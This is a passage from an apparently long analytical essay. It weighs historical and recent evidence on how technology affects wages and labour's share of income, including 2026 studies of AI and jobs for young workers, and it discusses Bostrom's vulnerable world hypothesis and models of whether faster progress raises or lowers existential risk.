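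Allen explains the pause with a model of growth in which people save out of profits and rents. New technology raised the demand for capital, and the return on capital rose from near 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half. Owners of capital invested part of their profits, and after the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with what the technology required, so wages grew with output. This is close to the temporary loss in the task model, although British wages stalled instead of falling.

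Other historians dispute the numbers. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated the rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 as 39 percent instead of 46. He also notes that the 12 percent for wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, whereas Allen's own price index gives 18 percent. Two other wage series grow much faster over the same period. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's rises by 35 percent, and Gregory Clark's by 46.5 percent. If Clark is right, wages kept pace with output and there was no pause. But Allen rejects an earlier version of Clark's figures, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the faster series.

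Crafts's main objection concerns prices. Dividing wages by the prices of what workers bought, which was largely food, shows how well they lived. Calculating their share of national income requires the prices of what the country produced, which included a great deal of cotton cloth for export. Cloth was getting cheaper fast, so the two calculations give different answers. Crafts uses the prices of what Britain produced and estimates that labour's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. The share of profits did grow, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

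Crafts concludes that the gains didn't go mainly to the rich, because the gains were small. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year in the six decades after 1770. Population grew by more than 1 percent a year, and he estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have pushed wages down by about a quarter. An accelerationist could fairly say that industrial technology prevented a serious fall in British workers' living standards, and that faster invention would have helped them sooner.

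This changes who was to blame for the pause more than what workers experienced. Even with Allen's more generous price index, a gain of 18 percent over sixty years is less than 0.3 percent a year. People who cite the industrial revolution as a warning about AI probably can't claim that factory owners took all the gains, but they can still say that workers can wait two generations for a famous wave of inventions to make them noticeably richer.

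### What the Luddites objected to

National averages are also a poor guide to what happened to the people whose jobs were at stake. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader they had made up. Many of these original Luddites worked with machines every day, although "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology.

Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had used knitting frames for about two centuries. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings out of cut and sewn cloth, hired people without apprenticeships and paid less than the customary rates. Knitters often smashed those employers' frames and left a neighbour's frames alone. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, did object to a machine, the shearing frame, because it could do the work of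 several of them. Old laws had restricted some finishing machinery, but Parliament repealed them in 1809 after manufacturers lobbied for repeal.

The workers had few legal ways to bargain. Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and 1800, and almost no workers could vote. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called the machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop it, made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

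The croppers were right about their own prospects, as their trade disappeared within about a generation. The earnings of handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home, fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century. Their great-grandchildren were far better off than any weaver had been, but that did not compensate a weaver in 1820. A pension or decent poor relief would have helped him a lot, without anyone having to stop the machines.

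### The argument of *Power and Progress*

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson built a general argument on this history in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They criticize what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that higher productivity raises wages. They think this happens only when technology makes additional workers more valuable to employers and when workers have enough power to claim part of the gain.

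The wage employers will pay depends on how much one more worker would add, which can differ greatly from average output per worker. In a fully automatic factory with a single caretaker, output per worker is enormous, but the owner has no reason to hire a second caretaker or raise the first one's wage. By contrast, a technology that lets nurses do tests that once required a doctor makes an additional nurse worth more. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore care about whether engineers try mainly to replace people or to extend what people can do.

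Acemoglu and Johnson's starkest example of why bargaining power matters is the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. After 1793 it made cotton from the American South much more profitable. Enslaved people, who couldn't bargain or leave, produced far more and received none of the gain, and planters forced many of them to move west, away from their families, to open new cotton land. Acemoglu and Johnson contrast this with the decades after the Second World War, when American and European unions negotiated pay rises in line with productivity and industry created new tasks about as quickly as it automated old ones.

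They want governments to strengthen unions, encourage inventions that complement workers, and stop taxing wages more heavily than equipment. The last proposal is the easiest to defend, because a tax system that favours machines will lead some firms to automate even where people would do the work more cheaply before tax.

### Later wages, cheaper goods and the trouble with steering

Accelerationists can answer that British wages did catch up, and not because of unions. The timing partly supports this. Real wages were already growing by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, before unions gained secure legal status in 1871 and before most working men could vote. Allen's explanation, that capital accumulated until wages rose, fits those decades better than one based on bargaining power. After 1860 wages grew faster than output, which is consistent with Acemoglu and Johnson's account, but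 cheap American grain also raised the buying power of British wages from the 1870s. We can't tell from this history how much of the recovery was due to unions.

Another reply is that technology makes goods cheaper. Nordhaus estimated that competition passes most of an innovation's value on to customers, and most workers are also customers. A cashier who loses her job to a self-service till still pays a little less for groceries. However, real wages already account for falling prices, so cheap cotton can't make up for stagnant real wages. The reply works only for gains that price indexes miss, such as a new medicine that earlier workers couldn't have bought at any price. These gains can be large, and the long-run fall in child deaths is probably the best example.

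Steering invention is also difficult because it is hard to predict whether a technology will replace workers or complement them. Nobody could have classified the cash machine correctly in advance. It took over the main task of bank tellers, but it also made branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches and for decades employed at least as many tellers as before. A ministry trying to fund only complementary inventions would constantly face this problem, along with companies eager to describe whatever they sell as complementary. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that governments already influence invention through taxes, military contracts and research grants, so the choice is between steering deliberately and steering by accident. They have a point, but it supports removing an existing bias towards automation much more than picking individual technologies.

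Governments might instead leave the technology alone and share the proceeds. In the example with a wage of 70, automation cost workers 4 and gave owners an extra 14, so a tax of 4 on the owners would compensate the workers and still leave the owners with a gain of 10. This is a strong economic argument against slowing automation to protect wages, but the transfer is less secure politically, because workers need influence to obtain it and may have less influence once employers need them less.

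Transferring gains from owners to displaced workers is even harder when they live under different governments. Lancashire's mills made cloth cheaper for buyers everywhere, but they took customers from Indian spinners and weavers, and British rule left Indians little say over tariffs. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2 percent in 1900. This was partly because output elsewhere was growing so fast. Something similar could happen if AI systems owned in the United States or China replaced call-centre staff in Manila, since the Philippine government could not easily tax the profits. But poor countries can gain enormously by copying technology, as China and Indonesia did, and a good AI tutor or diagnostic tool might matter most where teachers and doctors are scarce.

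### AI and the first rung of the ladder

The clearest sign so far that AI might be changing the American labour market concerns people who are just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could speed up, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

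Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, so there was no sign of mass displacement. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

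AI is a plausible cause because the declines occurred mainly where people used it to replace human work, while employment was flat or rising where they used it to assist. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates, the usual rival explanation, had peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the work, adds that estimates which adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

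Past recessions give another reason for caution about attributing young workers' relative decline in employment to generative AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used government data on employment by industry in American states. They measured how much young workers' employment fell in industries exposed to generative AI relative to other industries, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. By the end of 2025 the relative decline was about 16 percent. Using the same ranking of industries, they found declines of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–2009 recession, both before generative AI was available.

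The resemblance isn't exact. After those recessions, employment in the exposed industries fell for older workers too, but recently their employment there seems to have held steady or grown slightly. The recent decline among young workers is also larger than Meng and Chen usually found in periods without a downturn. In a separate household survey, the decline was about 12 percent by one method but only 2 percent by another, and the smaller figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Meng and Chen conclude that young workers probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that the data can't show whether AI is responsible.

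*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, comes closer to testing the cause because it identifies which workers used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and accountants. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large gains in productivity.

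Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark as well, but it fell no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. The comparison could still miss some effects. For instance, a firm without chatbots might have hired fewer juniors because it was losing customers to a firm that had them, or because its managers expected to automate soon. The records also stop in December 2024, before companies could buy agents that finish whole software projects. American evidence on firms that adopted AI is mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study that found slower junior hiring at such firms, and another that associated GitHub's coding assistant Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

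Humlum and Vestergaard also found signs of the reinstatement effect. About 17 percent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, such as checking AI output, compared with about 8 percent of users whose employers did not. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other work. Adopters were somewhat more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for adopters who switched than for other workers, but there were too few of them to move the average.

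If young Americans were finding it much harder to get any job at all, unemployment should rise each summer as students graduate. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase for recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting graduates who wanted work but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the increase was still not significant.

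These findings can be consistent with the 19 percent gap, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed, even though she may lose years of training and pay. The most likely reading of all four studies is that some entry-level jobs have become harder to get, that AI may explain part of this, and that AI has so far done little to raise or lower most workers' pay.

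### Labour's share of American income

American workers' share of business income was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Across the whole economy, the share of gross domestic income going to pay and benefits has also dropped, to 49.6 percent in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 may be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half.

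Most of the fall in workers' share of business income came too early for AI to have caused it. The share was already mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 onwards, years before chatbots were common at work. On a version of the measure that leaves out certain business taxes, Haver Analytics puts the fall at about eight percentage points between 2000 and 2022. Using data up to early 2026, it concludes that a further decline because of AI "hasn't happened yet".

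Economists disagree about the earlier causes of the decline in workers' share of output. The International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income, and GDN Online adds globalisation. The recording changes would make part of the decline an illusion, whereas a decline caused by automation or weaker bargaining power would support Acemoglu and Johnson's argument.

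Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls, as it would in the task model if output grew enough. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent, less than half the 2.1 percent rise in output per hour. Part of the gap may come from the choice of price measures, as in Crafts's work on Britain, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for the prices of what consumers buy and output for the prices of what businesses produce.

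## How one dangerous invention could outweigh many useful ones

People can usually do something about the harm a technology causes once they notice it. British wages eventually rose during industrialisation, and a pension would have helped a ruined handloom weaver. Governments banned leaded petrol after doctors worked out how it harmed people. Such corrections come too late for many victims, and if a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to make them. Philosophers call this kind of danger an existential risk. The term also covers disasters that people would survive but never recover from, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

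Technologies can look beneficial on average even when they carry a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each of fifty new technologies has a 99 percent chance of making the world 5 percent richer and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Each one raises expected income by about 4 percent (0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04), so by that measure each is worth having. After all fifty, expected income is almost seven times what it was, but this figure combines a 60 percent chance that the world is more than eleven times as rich with a 40 percent chance that everyone is dead. After 500 such technologies, expected income would be enormous, but the chance of survival would be below 1 percent. Anyone who cares about surviving therefore has to consider the chance of extinction separately from expected income.

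### Small risks, repeated

If each of *n* developments has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent chance each, fifty developments carry a total risk of about 39.5 percent, and the total passes 50 percent at the sixty-ninth. Making each development safer can greatly reduce the total risk. With a 0.1 percent chance each, the total for fifty would be about 4.9 percent.

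By the same numbers, a clean record proves little. If each development has a 1 percent chance of doing catastrophic harm, there is a 60 percent chance that fifty in a row will do none. Even at 5 percent each, the chance is about one in thirteen. The record is weaker still as evidence because only survivors can look back on it.

Real developments aren't independent, which can change the total risk. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all fifty technologies are safe and a 50 percent chance that each carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The average risk per technology is still 1 percent. Because the risk is concentrated in the worse case, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 32 percent, which remains high.

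Nobody knows the true value of *p*. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people shouldn't put numbers on such risks unless they understand the process that produces them, as astronomers do with asteroids from the asteroid belt. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, he rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. His objection is reasonable when someone presents 39.5 percent as a forecast, but small risks still add up to a large one if they are real and people keep taking them.

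### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since people can't un-invent things. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

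Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk, annoyed that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

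In that world, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students try to guess the reason, and some of them succeed. After a few cities have been destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

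Expertise in older technologies would not have helped anyone predict how dangerous a new one could be. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which holds today, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual",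 would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. People could recover from such a disaster, as Europe did from the Black Death, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever caused extinction. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether it is true, but he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

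### Malice, incentives and mistakes

The easy bomb is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation.

People with ordinary motives can also cause devastation. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful governments have an incentive to use a devastating weapon. By 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union had built up about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Striking first would have invited retaliation, because each side had submarines that the other could not expect to destroy in a surprise attack. If someone had invented an easy way to track the submarines, each government would have had a reason to attack first.

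In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much damage, but a great many people benefit from doing a little. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, where each driver would still gain by driving even though emissions that might warm the real planet by 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C.

Type-0 vulnerabilities come from mistakes. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Humanity was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about igniting the atmosphere.

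Physicists still disagree about more exotic accidents. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of experts on whether technology could ever make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, which would destroy everything the collapse reached. One argument that it couldn't is that such a collapse would already have happened naturally. Nielsen warns against similar reasoning in other cases, because natural processes arrange matter at random, whereas someone who understands the physics can look for dangerous arrangements. Some physicists refused to take part for fear that the media would use the results to attack current experiments. The organisers suspect that the same fear led some who did answer to give estimates that were too low, probably without realising it.

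### How many people could do great harm

Nuclear weapons gave a handful of governments the ability to kill hundreds of millions of people. Nine states had them when Bostrom wrote, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and the scarcity of fissile material still keeps the number of nuclear powers low.

Engineered pathogens might not stay limited to a few groups, as Bill Joy warned in 2000, because making them takes no rare materials. Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year to use. Most cities would probably survive one that produced a single small nuclear bomb. But with one that produced a pathogen able to kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

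Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, which suggests that the skill required was a real barrier in the 1990s. Better tools and instructions could lower this barrier.

Suppose that one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one would do it is about 0.1 percent. With 100,000 people it is nearly 10 percent, and with 10 million it is over 99.9 percent, even though nobody has become more malicious. Halving the share of malicious people would only reduce the last figure to about 99.3 percent. The calculation assumes that ability and motive are unrelated. That is probably too pessimistic as long as the skill takes years of training among colleagues who might notice something wrong.

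Well-meaning people can cause the same problem. If many laboratories independently decide whether to publish a dangerous result, it will become public if even one of them underestimates the risk. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### Does knowledge protect people faster than it endangers them?

Deutsch rejects the comparison with an urn. He told Walker that every white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient. He especially values fundamental science, since it can protect people from dangers nobody has thought of yet. For instance, a society that understands how immunity works is better prepared for new diseases.

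This objection weakens Bostrom's conclusion. If the first development carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and each safe development made the next one 5 percent less dangerous, the chance of catastrophe over fifty developments would be about 17 percent, instead of 39.5 percent if the risk stayed at 1 percent. It would never rise much above 18 percent, however many more developments followed. But these figures depend on knowledge reducing later risks that quickly, a question economists examine in models of growth and catastrophe.

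Deutsch adds that nearly every past civilisation perished for lack of knowledge, often simple knowledge about hygiene or irrigation, and that none died from having too much science. This history is weak evidence about modern weapons, since no earlier civilisation could have built them. Deutsch doesn't think past cases can justify a prediction, and he cites them mainly to answer people who think they can.

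Deutsch also argues that far more people could work on defences than would ever work on attacks. Having more defenders may not be enough, though, if an attacker needs to succeed only once and defenders have to protect everyone in time. Deutsch admits that too few people are working on defences against artificial pandemics. Defences can also be dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids because someone could use them to steer one towards the Earth, but Deutsch thinks people should develop them faster.

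Nielsen agrees that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire threatens a city much less if it has fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. But he also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, and the idea of fire seems absurd until their chemists learn that magnesium, once alight, can burn in carbon dioxide. From then on, anyone who understands the chemistry could set the deserts on fire. Nielsen hasn't worked through the chemistry in detail, but the example shows that ignorance can protect a society, and that a discovery can remove that protection before anyone has a defence.

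Nielsen calls the rival to Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is the view that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and world politics stay as they are. No ordinary experiment could decide between the two views, because they concern every technology people might ever build. Nielsen believed the hypothesis for most of his life but now has doubts. He complains that many technologists still assume it without argument.

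People who know how to remove a danger may still not do it. In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), a debate with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, Deutsch traced all problems to a lack of knowledge, while Rees was hopeful about technology but pessimistic about politics. The Cold War supports Rees. Leaders on both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they knew how to dismantle warheads, but decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Deutsch could reply that the leaders lacked political knowledge, but then people would need to gain that knowledge in time too.

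The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventors don't draw from the urn at random. Technologies build on one another, so he thinks researchers could map them in advance and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to a car mechanic knowing which parts are likely to fail. Such a map would give governments an alternative to watching everyone, but the dangerous inventions would still be possible. It could also show attackers where to look, the same problem Szilard had with his secret.

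### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom considers halting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively and creating strong global governance. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever, but he favours holding back particularly dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would help if the danger came from a few governments, but not much if one malicious person could cause a catastrophe.

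This leaves policing and global governance. To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send a drone. He chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person each year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

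Police would have to stop individuals, while a global authority would have to stop states from attacking one another or refusing to police their own citizens. Bostrom argues that governments might need to build these systems before a black ball appears, because a surveillance network takes years to build, while a blogger could publish a deadly discovery within days. They could keep the network mostly switched off until a black ball appeared. But he accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could turn on.

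Bostrom doesn't recommend adopting the Panopticon now, though critics sometimes read him that way. He says only that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. For example, these measures could protect despots, put pressure on unpopular minorities or allow one bad ideology to capture a world government.

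It is also unclear whether surveillance would work. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing a catastrophic attack, and that the system correctly identifies 99.9 percent of both the guilty and the innocent. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter, and would still miss eight plotters. The system would prevent enormous harm if each attack could destroy one city, but missing eight plotters would be a failure if a single attack could kill billions.

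The system might even create more plotters. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want everything destroyed, as happens to the scientist Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. A novel is weak evidence, but the possibility matters because Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a group for the police to catch and says little about what makes people join it.

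Nielsen thinks people should at least explore whether they could design surveillance that protects liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet abuses have been rarer than he would have expected. But Apple can't imprison its customers, and they can switch to another company's phone, whereas nobody could leave a worldwide police system.

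Deutsch calls Bostrom's remedy "a recipe for totalitarianism" and thinks it would also slow the growth of knowledge that people need to survive. Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk instead of reducing it. For example, if such a state had a 1 percent chance each year of falling under a permanent tyranny, the repeated-risk formula would again give a chance of about 39.5 percent over fifty years.

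This objection counts against the remedy, but it doesn't make a dangerous invention any less likely. Someone can believe that the world is vulnerable, reject the Panopticon, and support narrower measures such as vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens. American laboratories already vet these workers, although a malicious researcher can look for a job in a country with looser rules.

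## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe

Someone who thinks inventions can cause a catastrophe may still want them sooner. If fifty inventions each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 39.5 percent whether people make them over fifty years or over twenty-five. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make the inventions safer. Meanwhile, other dangers grow with time. The longer governments keep nuclear arsenals, the more chances there are for a false alarm to start a war.

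State risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as the first test of a new kind of bomb. Both contribute to the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the total hazard *H*, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−*H*). For example, a total hazard of 0.3 means a 74 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

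### Bringing everything forward a year

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all ended up a year ahead of where they would have been. Quality of life mostly rises over time, so people would be better off at almost every date, which is the usual economic case for faster progress. But humanity will end one day, and Ord shows that the overall value of the advance depends on whether the end also comes a year sooner.

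If the date of humanity's end is fixed, bringing progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality of life, which could be much higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity only loses a year at today's quality of life. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

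Suppose that humanity has four years left, with quality of life at 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. If progress comes a year sooner and the end date stays the same, those years become 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. If the end also comes a year sooner, the remaining years are 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9.

An asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast technology advanced. A nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy might come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't try to judge which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that historians have shown how much progress improved people's lives, but not that it won't make humanity's end come sooner. He thinks economists overlooked the problem because their models usually assume an infinite future, in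 which each year can borrow from the next forever, like a Ponzi scheme.

Optimists can reply that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose humanity's final year would be 10 times as good as the present one. Advancing progress by a year would then gain 9 times the present year's value if the date of humanity's end is fixed, and lose one present year's value if the end comes a year sooner as a result. Faster progress is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fixed end is above 10 percent. Ord considers this a promising way to save the argument. Someone who thinks the present is bad on balance, perhaps because of factory farming, would also favor skipping a year of it, but few accelerationists would make that argument.

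Technology might also protect humanity from natural threats, but Ord answers that these pose little risk. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century. Others argue that a society that stops growing will decay. Ord finds this plausible, but if growth of 3 to 5 percent a year keeps a society stable, the argument supports raising growth from 2 percent only as far as 5 percent.

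Faster progress could also lower the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose existing weapons create a small risk every year until someone finds a way to make them harmless. Finding it a year sooner removes a year of that risk. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote, and two economists have built a theory on it.

### Less time in danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the risk of catastrophe is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth, which "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

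In Leopold Aschenbrenner's original paper, society divides its research between ordinary and safety technologies (Aschenbrenner 2020). Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the odds of surviving in the long run. By December 2024, he and Philip Trammell had revised the paper to use a simpler model, which treats technology as a single quantity that everyone advances together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) concluded that acceleration usually reduces the total risk unless policy fails badly or haste is itself dangerous. The 2025 version puts more weight on finding the safest speed, which allows for the possibility that technology could advance too fast.

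The simplest model in the 2024 version contains only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and the world passes through each level once. The risk from each level is therefore its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there:

*H* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology is advancing. If the speed doubles at every level, the world spends half as long at each, and the total hazard halves.

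By the same reasoning, stopping technological progress would eventually be fatal. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

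People living through an acceleration could be right to think it is making the world more dangerous during their lifetimes. If the next few levels of technology are riskier than the present one, faster progress raises the hazard rate in the near term, even though it reduces the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore noted in slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual assumption that people who care most about the far future should be the most cautious.

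### Why richer societies might buy more safety

In this model, faster progress reduces the total risk only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, however fast progress is. Technology has probably made extinction more likely over the past century, so an accelerationist needs a reason to expect that trend to reverse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety is a luxury. In their second model, a government decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for a system that detects new diseases. New technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. While people are poor, they badly need the extra consumption, so the government spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises. As they become richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to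 their lives and their future is worth more to them, so the government spends more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

The curve brings the risk down far enough only if two conditions hold. First, safety spending has to be effective enough that the hazard rate would fall if people kept their consumption at its old level and spent everything they gained from new technology on safety. Second, the value of an extra dollar has to fall quickly as people get richer, by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence for the second condition. They assume the first because, without it, people could prevent a catastrophe only by giving up consumption altogether.

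In one illustration of the model, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the government discounts the future by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would remove the next ten years of risk, a cumulative hazard of about 0.011, and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

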